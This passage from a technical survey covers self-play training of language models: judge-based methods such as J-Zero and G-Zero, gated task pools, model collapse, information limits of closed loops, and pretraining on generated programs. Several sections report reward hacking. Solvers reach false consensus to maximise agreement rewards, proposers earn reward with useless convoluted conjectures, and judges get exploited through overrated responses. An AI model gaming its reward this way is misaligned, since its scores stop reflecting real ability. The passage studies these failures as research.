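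SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), also from 2024, needs no judge because it treats human-written responses as better than the model's own. In each round, the current model answers requests from a set of human demonstrations, and the next model is trained to favour the human responses over those answers. As the model's responses become more like the human ones, it has less left to learn. SPIN can get more out of a set of demonstrations than simple imitation does, but it still needs the demonstrations and trains the model only to match them.

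*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons chosen to include misleading length, formatting or tone. GPT-5.1 picked the better response 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%. With a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task, both reached 75%. The comparisons were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure a judge's everyday accuracy. They are more relevant to training, where reward hacking favours the responses that a judge overrates. Rubrics helped all nine models, but a person has to write them or trust a model to do so.

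### J-Zero's judge that keeps learning

A fixed judge also limits how far a model can improve. Once all of the model's responses look equally good to the judge, their scores no longer show which ones to learn from. J-Zero therefore trains the judge along with the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger earns more for tasks on which the Solver's responses score badly, and the Solver earns the judge's score. The judge then trains on pairs of responses. It does not choose the better response in each pair itself, since that would only repeat its existing opinions. Chu and colleagues decide this from how the responses were produced:

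- They count the Solver's response as better than the Challenger's response to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer.
- They count a response assembled from the Solver's answers to smaller subtasks as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked both assumptions by using Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses. In the first round, Claude preferred the Solver's response to the Challenger's in 87.9% of pairs, but this later fell to about 66%. It preferred the assembled response in only 21.1% of first-round pairs, so judged by its preferences, almost four-fifths of the labels favoring that response were wrong. That share was above half from the fourth round on and later reached 70% to 80%. Chu and colleagues explain that dividing a task helps only once the Solver can handle the parts.

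The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The first column averages scores on tests of mathematics, general reasoning and following exact instructions. The second averages scores on three open-ended benchmarks, which cover requests such as creative writing and personal advice.

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
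| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. The version with a fixed judge improved at a similar rate to J-Zero for three rounds and then levelled off, which fits the idea that it had reached its judge's limit.

But the fixed judge already accounts for 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. That judge was a published 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences curated by people and AI models together. The "zero data" in J-Zero's title does not count this preference data. R-Zero had no such judge, so comparing the two partly measures the value of those preferences. Models also grade the open-ended benchmarks, and they may favor some of the same answers as the judge.

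### G-Zero's hints

In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to do without a judge. A Proposer writes a request and a hint, and a Generator responds once without the hint and once with it. The method trains the Generator to prefer the response with the hint, on the assumption that it is better.

To reward the Proposer, the system measures how much the hint changes the Generator's view of its own unaided response. For a response of T tokens, the measure is

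δ = (1/T) · Σ [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request and hint)]

where each probability also depends on the tokens before it. A δ of 0.05, typical of the training data, means that the hint makes each token about 5% less likely on average. An obvious or irrelevant hint leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged and earns little.

SPADE also rewards its proposer for useful hints, but it measures whether the hint helps the solver succeed. G-Zero's δ measures only how much the hint changes the response, and a confident but mistaken hint can change it as much as a good one. The mathematical guarantee for an idealised version of G-Zero includes a term for wrongly labelled pairs, so it is useful only if the response with the hint is usually better. The G-Zero researchers don't test this directly, whereas Chu and colleagues did so for J-Zero's pairs.

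The Generator trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In its basic form, DPO minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. G-Zero divides each logarithm by the length of its response so that long responses don't dominate.

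A hint can also give away the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that this happens most often when δ is high, so they train only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. The filter made little difference. After one round, the average score for Qwen3-8B-Base was 35.0 with the filter and 34.7 without it, compared with 34.0 before training.

Two rounds raised the Qwen model's average over seven measures from 34.0 to 35.4, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 42.8 to 43.9. Llama's largest gain was in general conversation, where its AlpacaEval score rose from 24.1 to 27.9. More than 70% of the Qwen model's training pairs were advice, writing or other open-ended requests, yet its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 7.2% to 12.4%.

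These gains are small, and the systems are hard to rank because results vary between research groups. In G-Zero's experiments, R-Zero lowered the share of instruction-following prompts on which Qwen3-8B-Base met every requirement from 43.1% to 37.6%. In J-Zero's experiments with the same base model, R-Zero raised a similar measure from 46.4% to 50.5%.

### A gate on the tasks

R-Zero, J-Zero and G-Zero differ mainly in how they reward the model. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that it matters more which tasks enter training in the first place. They tested this with programs, where the true answers are available for comparison even when the model doesn't train on them. They used AZR's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output, and one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles. The researchers varied three things:

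- The gate, when on, admits a task only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal that the system can read enters the training pool.
- The solver earns a reward either for predicting the real output or for agreeing with itself. In the second case, each of its 16 answers earns the share of the group that matches it.
- The proposer earns more when the solver fails. The system decides whether the solver has failed by using either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed.

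They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program returns one whole number. The table gives the accuracy after training.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
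| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language. Every run with the gate improved on these scores, including those that gave the solver no feedback on whether its answers were correct. Without the gate, every Python run ended near zero. The experiment omits the eighth combination, which has the gate on, a claimed output for the proposer and the real output for the solver.

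The runs without the gate failed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum by giving the same answer 16 times, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, the Python solvers had learned to agree almost perfectly while getting almost nothing right. Agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, so these bad tasks earned the highest rewards.

A solver rewarded for the real output failed in Python because the pool filled with programs that had no fixed output. Some depended on the arbitrary order in which Python stores certain items, and others on how it displays decimals. The tiny language has no such programs, and solvers rewarded the same way in that language stayed close to their starting accuracy.

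Pu and colleagues also report what they call a paradox. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, performance in Python collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the real output. They think such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver can reach a false consensus sooner. However, both Python runs ended near zero, and in the tiny language the run that used the real output in the proposer's reward ended higher, at 38% compared with 18%.

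To find out how strict the gate has to be, the researchers let through a fixed share of the Python tasks that should have failed. They rewarded the solver based on agreement and the proposer based on the claimed output.

| Failed tasks let through | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The first sign of trouble, well before the collapse, was a widening gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks. With a 5% leak, the gap had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy had hardly changed. The problem took longer to show up in an average over a wider set of tests, which was still slightly above its starting level with a 40% leak. In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps before the researchers began to let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under a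 strict gate. This difference is hard to reconcile with the small effect of a 5% leak from the start.

Even with a strict filter on the proposer's tasks, the model stopped improving once the solver had exhausted the older tasks in the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of new tasks passed the filter.

The gate uses a Python interpreter to run each program twice, which checks the task without giving the solver the right answer. Agreement among the solver's answers can then be a useful reward, probably because the model is already good enough at Python that its most common answer to many well-defined tasks is correct. R-Zero's filter also selects tasks for training, but it relies on agreement among the Solver's own answers, which can be high on a meaningless question. Open-ended tasks have no equivalent of the interpreter. J-Zero and G-Zero check the format of each request and penalise repetition,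 but neither has an outside test of whether a request makes sense.

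## Why self-generated training loops stall or degrade

Many loops that train on their own data stop improving after a few rounds, as R-Zero's did, and some collapse, as Pu and colleagues' did without a strict gate. These failures look similar on a graph of test scores but have different causes. Errors can build up when nothing filters the data, a proposer can earn its reward with useless tasks, and a model can keep repeating a few patterns. Some also argue more generally that a closed loop has to stall because it cannot create information.

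### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that occurs when each generation of a model trains on unfiltered output from the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) divides it into two stages. The models first lose rare cases. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Rare cases can disappear even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose each generation trains on M words sampled from the previous model. A word with probability q is missing from the whole sample with probability

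(1 − q)^M

Suppose each model copies the word frequencies in a sample of 1,000 words from the previous model. A word that makes up one in every 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being missing from the sample. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of 0, so it never comes back. If the process ran for long enough, only one word would be left. Real networks add other errors, since a network may be too small to represent the data or may not learn it fully.

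Shumailov and colleagues tested a self-generated training loop with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Training on real Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, and these continuations became the next generation's training set. Over the following generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the rise was minor.

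The generated text became more predictable overall, but later models also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Part of the narrowing may come from beam search, which the researchers used to generate the text. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation, so it favours common phrases from the start.

Collapse can also be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that, in simple models of word frequencies, the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 1,000 times should last about a hundred times as long as one that occurred ten times.

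### Keeping the original data

In Shumailov and colleagues' main setup, each generation's output replaced the previous training set. On the web, new text joins the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Each generation wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new collection replaced the old one, error on test stories rose from generation to generation. When the researchers added it to all the earlier data, error stayed level or fell.

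When the researchers replaced the old stories with a purely generated collection that grew at the same rate, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so a larger training set alone did not prevent collapse. Even the "real" data in this experiment, TinyStories, was generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It prevented collapse because it stayed in the training set unchanged.

For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues can prove why this works. If new data replace the old, every generation adds about the same amount of error, and after n generations the total is proportional to n. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the training set at generation i, and it adds error in proportion to 1/i². The total is then proportional to

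1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. For the purely generated collection that keeps growing, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum increases ever more slowly but has no upper limit.

Models can still degrade when data is accumulated. In a test with generated faces, the error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, because generated examples come to outnumber real ones. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) finds that image generators in such loops gradually shift from producing new images to reproducing their training images, and that careful selection of the training data slows this shift.

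*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to forecast how likely a model is to lose most of its coverage of a rare group within a given number of rounds. It also allows for models that lose a group and later recover it.

### What a filter changes

STaR, ReST-EM and the theorem provers discard answers that fail a check, whereas the models in the collapse experiments trained on everything. An answer key or proof checker tests the answers from outside the model in every round, so wrong answers have much less chance to build up. STaR and ReST-EM also restart training from the original model each round, which preserves what it learned from human text. The collapse results therefore provide little evidence about whether such loops will fail, or how fast.

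The sampling problem remains, because a filter that removes wrong solutions can't add correct ones that the model didn't write. If a model uses a valid method in 1% of its tries, a set of 32 tries will not include that method 72% of the time. A loop with a sound filter is therefore more likely to lose variety than correctness. R-Zero has less protection against errors, since its majority vote can accept the same one round after round.

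### Conjectures that are hard but useless

A proposer's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeds, so it can rise while the tasks become less useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the plateau in long theorem-proving runs to this weakness. The proposer, called the Conjecturer, learns to write artificially complicated statements. These earn a high reward because the Solver proves them only some of the time, but training on them does little to improve the Solver on the problems people want solved.

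They studied this on 3,323 Lean problems that a program had translated from ordinary mathematics. All the roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), one round works as follows:

1. Conjecture: for each problem that the Solver has never solved, the Conjecturer writes a related but simpler one.
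2. Solve: the Solver makes eight attempts at every original and generated problem, and Lean checks them.
3. Judge: a third copy, the Guide, scores each generated problem on how closely it relates to the unsolved one and how cleanly it is stated.
4. Update: the Solver trains on its correct proofs, and the Conjecturer trains on its rewards.

The Conjecturer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score, so the Conjecturer gains little from a problem that is difficult but messy. The difficulty score is the share of the Solver's attempts that fail, but it drops to 0 if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the round. A problem that the Solver proves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75 for difficulty, and a Guide score of 0.5 reduces the reward to 0.375.

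Without the Guide, the Conjecturer began to produce many more solvable problems after about 4 million generated outputs, but the Solver made no faster progress on the original problems. More than 80% of the new statements had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Such statements may be hard only because they contain so much to sort through. With the Guide, the new statements stayed close to the originals in length and form. For example, the guided Conjecturer took an unsolved theorem about the sides of a triangle and derived a version that fixes the order of the side lengths, which is a natural step in a proof by cases.

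To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems each method had solved so far and extended it to estimate where that share would level off.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the original problems only | Baseline |
| Conjecturer sees no unsolved problems, no Guide | No better than the baseline |
| Conjecturer sees unsolved problems but never trains | Above the baseline |
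| Conjecturer sees unsolved problems and trains, no Guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full SGS | Estimated ceiling of 67.1%, about 7% above the baseline |

Most of the gain came from showing the Conjecturer the unsolved problems. The Guide raised the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points, and the estimate itself varied by 1.1% when the researchers dropped half the data points. But SGS did better with the Guide at every stage of training. The Guide also clearly prevented the drift towards long statements, which might matter more in longer runs.

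After generating 8 million outputs, SGS also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning alone never solved. After 6.3 million, it had solved more of the full set than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did in four tries per problem. SGS had an advantage in this comparison because by then it had used about 1,900 outputs per original problem and had trained on the same problems it was solving.

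The researchers still did some of the guiding themselves, by reading generated problems during a long trial run and revising the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The Guide itself did not learn, and Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require one that does.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. If the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. To counter the drift towards artificial statements, they propose a measure of the variety in a set of conjectures and a conjecturing method that increases that variety. Outside theorem proving, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, point out that a program rewarded for unpredictable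 output can earn its reward by adding random bytes, so they reward its contribution to the learner's progress instead.

### Fewer ways to answer

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, even when every reward is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.4 and by method B with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong the other half of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so both methods earn the same advantage of 0.5. But the model uses A four times as often, so A gets four times as much reinforcement. If the model kept a separate score for each outcome, a training step of size 1 would change the probabilities as follows:

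| Outcome | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.400 | 0.497 |
| Method B | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Wrong answer | 0.500 | 0.396 |

The model is now 4.6 times as likely to produce A as B, up from 4 times, although both are correct. Chance makes this worse, because a group of attempts that happens to contain no B can only lower B's probability.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. For a choice among options with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tracked entropy while training 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of AZR, a system that writes and solves its own Python tasks. Entropy fell during training in both models, but stayed higher in the proposer's output than in the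 solver's. A 3-billion-parameter version with an untrained proposer also kept more entropy than the one with both roles trained, perhaps because only one role was changing the weights.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily improve performance, however, since AZR scored slightly lower with an untrained proposer. Chae and colleagues also tried giving the proposer its highest reward for tasks the solver gets right half the time. This had little effect on entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

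With many tries per problem, the base models solved slightly more problems than the AZR models. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern for ordinary RLVR, but here the difference was not statistically significant, so self-written tasks may preserve variety better than a fixed set of tasks. Chae and colleagues still conclude that the base model sets the limit.

A loss of entropy in the solver can also stop the proposer from learning. Bailey and colleagues first trained their Solver with CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, compares the attempts in a group. The Solver soon gave nearly the same proof every time, so its success rate on most problems was either 0 or 1. The Conjecturer, which proposes the problems, gets no reward for problems with those success rates, so it stopped improving. They instead trained the Solver only on correct proofs of problems that it gets right at most half the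 time, and entropy remained stable. They suggest that CISPO might also work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the base model.

### The same skill in different words

Entropy cannot show whether a proposer keeps setting the same kind of task. One question might give the number of heads and legs in a yard of chickens and rabbits, and another might give the number of vehicles and wheels in a car park. The questions share few words, but a solver needs the same pair of equations for both.

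R-Zero penalizes its Challenger for questions that share wording with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training even as the questions became more repetitive. The Challenger could repeat questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty doesn't cover, or change a question's story while keeping the same solution method.

R-Diverse compares solution methods instead. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The system stores these lists from every round. A new question then incurs an extra penalty of

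½ · max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, a − 0.25)

where m is its similarity to the closest stored question and a is its average similarity to all of them. A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.2 for resembling one earlier question and 0.05 for being close to the collection as a whole. To keep the Solver from forgetting older skills, 30% of its training data comes from earlier rounds.

| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
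|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds, while R-Zero usually levels off or declines after three. R-Diverse's advantage at three rounds is small, which means much of the benefit comes from the later rounds. Its two helper models also provide outside knowledge that R-Zero doesn't have. The Solver still learns from majority votes, so more varied questions may delay the damage from wrong labels without preventing it.

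### Can a closed loop add information?

Even if all these faults were fixed, one could still argue that a closed loop must run out of new information. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that when one model proposes, solves and verifies, all three roles draw on the same weights. Generating questions, answers and scores from those weights rearranges what they contain but adds no information in Claude Shannon's 1948 sense of a reduction in uncertainty.

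The mathematical basis is the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data a model has learned from, and Y whatever the model then generates. If Y depends on W only through X,

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. A model that has never seen the result of a football match can write a thousand match reports, but reading them all will tell nobody who won. The inequality no longer applies once somebody who knows the result marks the reports as right or wrong, because Y then depends on W by a second route. Even so, each mark provides at most one bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

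Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turned the idea into a measurement. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's. The learnable information gain is the increase in its average prediction error from the old data to the new. If the small model fits the old data exactly, the gain in round t is

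KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old)

where KL is the distance between the two distributions and H is the entropy of each. Suppose 90% of the old questions were algebra and 10% geometry, and the new ones are half and half. The gain is 1.27 bits per question. In the reverse case, where an even mixture narrows to 90% algebra, the distance and the drop in entropy cancel out and the gain is 0.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. Unlike the gain, policy entropy, reward variance and two measures of varied wording did not signal the decline in advance. Their remedy gives more weight to examples that are unusually hard for the small model to predict. It also stops training once the gain has been below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

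The small model also predicts random text poorly, so a round of gibberish would score as a large gain on this measure even though it contains nothing to learn.

### What a limited learner gains from computation

AlphaZero obviously challenges the claim that closed loops cannot produce anything new. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, and a short program could in principle find it by trying every continuation. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing from a record of perfect play that it couldn't work out from the rules, but no real player has that much computing power. Similarly, the number 3,599 determines its prime factors, but most people learn something from being told that they are 59 and 61.

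Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point with AlphaZero's chess and propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with a limited computing budget can extract from data. Let X be the data, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to X within a time limit T. The best one, P*, minimises

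|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and the second term measures what still looks random to this learner.

A thousand coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than "heads and tails are equally likely", which takes few bits to write. A strictly alternating sequence also has little, because a short program predicts it completely. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to describe and that the learner has enough time to use.

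Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. Their simpler method takes the network's loss on each piece of data when it first sees it, subtracts its loss on the same piece after training, and adds up the differences. If the losses on four pieces are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits at first and 2 bits each after training, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. This method is not rigorous. Their other method is slower and usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets in much the same order.

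Epiplexity, a measure of the learnable structure in data, was tested on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. Language models received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models learned the simple pattern almost at once, so the data had little epiplexity. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result was effectively random for them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the data had high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and took the same computation to run, so computation can create learnable structure but doesn't always do so.

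Liu and colleagues applied the simpler method to AZR's three types of task. Induction tasks, in which the solver writes the program, had much higher epiplexity than the other two types, and stronger proposers wrote tasks with higher epiplexity. Over repeated rounds of self-play, however, epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Liu and colleagues recommend matching task difficulty to the solver, letting the model's size or reasoning time grow, and having the system look for outside information that suits its current level. They caution that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and that a model can learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with a given task.

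The information argument rules out learning facts that follow from neither the weights nor the rules, such as the result of an unseen match or the behaviour of an undocumented machine. A closed loop can only guess at those, so learning them requires documents, measurements or people. But the argument allows a loop to keep working out the consequences of Go's rules or Lean's axioms, as long as it has enough computing power to find them and a model large enough to hold them. It can't explain why R-Zero peaks within a few rounds, because a model that still fails about half of its mathematics benchmarks has hardly exhausted what follows from the rules of arithmetic. Wrong majority answers and repetitive questions are more likely causes.

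## Pretraining on generated data alone

AZR and R-Zero start from models pretrained on human text. Minimo started from random weights, but only in three tiny fields of mathematics. In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues extended the idea to pretraining by training two small networks from random weights, using only the output of programs that one of the networks generated. They measured how well the other network predicted real text, images, audio and music, none of which had been in its training data.

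### Learning from random programs

It may seem odd that the output of arbitrary programs could help a network predict text. The idea goes back to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from 1964. To predict how a sequence continues, it considers every program whose output begins with that sequence, x, and adds up their weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program in bits)

A program that is 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much, so simple explanations dominate. If a program of N bits produced the sequence, this method makes fewer than N mistakes before it predicts everything correctly. No computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. But a network that learns to predict the output of many random programs should come to approximate it.

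Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. They ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps and trained on outputs of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and some also became slightly better at other algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. They did not test on natural data, and they noted that random programs, unlike human text, may not suit the tasks people care about. They also proved that the method can favour some programs over others and remain universal, as long as every program has some chance of being drawn.

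Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced the programs with neural networks that had random weights. Each network turned random characters into a partly regular sequence, which could pass through further random networks. After training on about 20 million such sequences, a model predicted Wikipedia text and code better than chance. It also beat a simple statistical model that used the frequencies of short character strings in the same passage, and larger models did better. With further training on real data, a pretrained model reached about the same loss as a model trained only on real data. It needed about a million fewer real examples, but had already trained on about 20 million synthetic ones. It still failed at some simple tasks, such as reading six random bits and repeating them in reverse.

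Both studies fixed the source of the data in advance. Cowsik and colleagues let a second network learn which programs to write.

### One round of self-play pretraining

The two networks are the generator and the learner, and they have the same design. A round runs as follows:

1. Write: the generator writes a batch of programs. The system adds some programs from earlier rounds and some altered copies of programs that earned high rewards.
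2. Run: a universal machine, which can in principle carry out any computation, runs each program within fixed limits on time and memory. The output is a sequence of bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255.
3. Predict: the learner predicts each byte from the ones before it and takes one training step.
4. Reward: reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write programs that extend the learner's recent progress.

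The machine has a row of cells that each hold a number. Its eight instructions move left or right along the row, raise or lower a number, mark the start and end of a loop, read a random byte, or output a number. One program the generator found is `+[.++]`. The first plus sign raises the cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat their contents until the cell holds 0. Each pass outputs the number and then adds 2, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After 255 the number wraps round to 1, so it never reaches 0 and the loop runs until the machine stops it at the length limit.

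Every string of instructions is a valid program, so the system doesn't need AZR's filters for code that fails. The researchers did add some human knowledge through ten extra instructions that abbreviate patterns common in human-written programs. One of them, L, triples a number and adds the result to the next cell.

### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

Cowsik and colleagues rejected a reward for unpredictable output because it would favour programs such as `,.`, which only copies a random byte to its output. Limiting the reward to moderate difficulty wouldn't help. If a program alternates random bytes with predictable ones, the learner's loss averages about 4 bits per byte, but it gains nothing from the random half.

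The final reward depends on the learner's weights. Let m be the change in the weights since the halfway point of training so far, and let u be the change that training on a program's output would cause now. The reward is

r = |u · m|

The dot product scales each weight roughly as the training algorithm does, then multiplies the two changes weight by weight and adds up the results. For a learner with three weights and m = (0.4, 0.1, 0), a program that builds on recent learning might have u = (0.3, 0.2, 0), which scores 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. A program the learner has mastered hardly changes the weights, so it scores almost nothing. Random bytes change the weights in a direction unrelated to past progress, such as u = (0, 0, 0.5), so they score 0.

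The researchers tested this reward by replacing it with alternatives in a 1-million-parameter model. The table gives the learner's loss in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Generator's reward | Web text | Images | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| Same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
| m measured over the last step only | 6.39 | 7.22 | 3.35 |
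| Actual fall in loss after a training step | 7.40 | 7.59 | 4.14 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 |

The standard reward did best on all three, but on text and melodies, shuffled rewards gave about three-quarters of its improvement over random programs. Much of that improvement must therefore come from something other than rewarding the right programs. One possible source is the stock of programs that the system copies and alters, because the system deliberately keeps a variety of lengths and loop depths in it.

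The predictions in the table are still poor. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte, and knowing only that English text uses 95 printable characters lowers it to about 6.6.

### Results on natural data

The main experiments used models with fewer than 25 million parameters and a context of 4,096 one-byte tokens. Training used up to 34 billion tokens of program output. No natural data changed the weights of either network, but the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by measuring loss on samples of web text and DNA, so natural data still influenced training indirectly.

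For each kind of data, they took the lowest loss that any model or group of models had reached at each level of computation C. The losses followed a power law,

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is the floor at which the loss would level off. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. For one encoding of audio, α was 0.260 and the reduction is about 45%. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, so the self-play models approached their floor at least as fast. That floor should be higher, however, because the learner never sees the facts and vocabulary that natural text would teach it.

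The exponents also depend on how the data are arranged. The same set of small photographs gave an exponent of 0.145 when all the red values came first, then all the green, then all the blue, but 0.066 when each pixel's three values were kept together. A difference this large makes it hard to conclude much from small gaps between self-play and ordinary training.

Random programs from the same machine gave much slower improvement. Cowsik and colleagues also tried random grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols. For example, if S can become either (S) or (), repeated replacement gives (), (()), ((())) and so on. Models trained on text from such grammars did better than the self-play models on natural text and code, where phrases and expressions nest inside one another, but worse on images, music, audio and speech.

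### Sequences the generator discovered

Some of the generator's programs produce well-known mathematical sequences, with numbers wrapping round to 0 after 255. The table compares the round in which the researchers first saw each kind of sequence with the round in which they would expect random programs to first produce it.

| Sequence | Example output | First seen in self-play | Expected from random programs |
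|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Round 0 | About round 105 |
| Geometric | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | Round 256 | After round 53,000 |
| Fibonacci | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | Round 512 | After round 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 9, 25, 59, 111 | Round 512 | After round 53,000 |
| Cubic | 0, 254, 236, 74 | Round 512 | After round 53,000 |

The arithmetic sequence in round 0 was luck, because the generator had not yet learned anything. Luck probably doesn't explain the others, because they are too rare. The geometric sequence comes from the program `+[.L>]`, which has six instructions and an end marker. Drawing at random from 19 symbols produces exactly that program about once in 19⁷, or 894 million, attempts. Other programs also produce geometric sequences, but the researchers found none among 164 million random programs.

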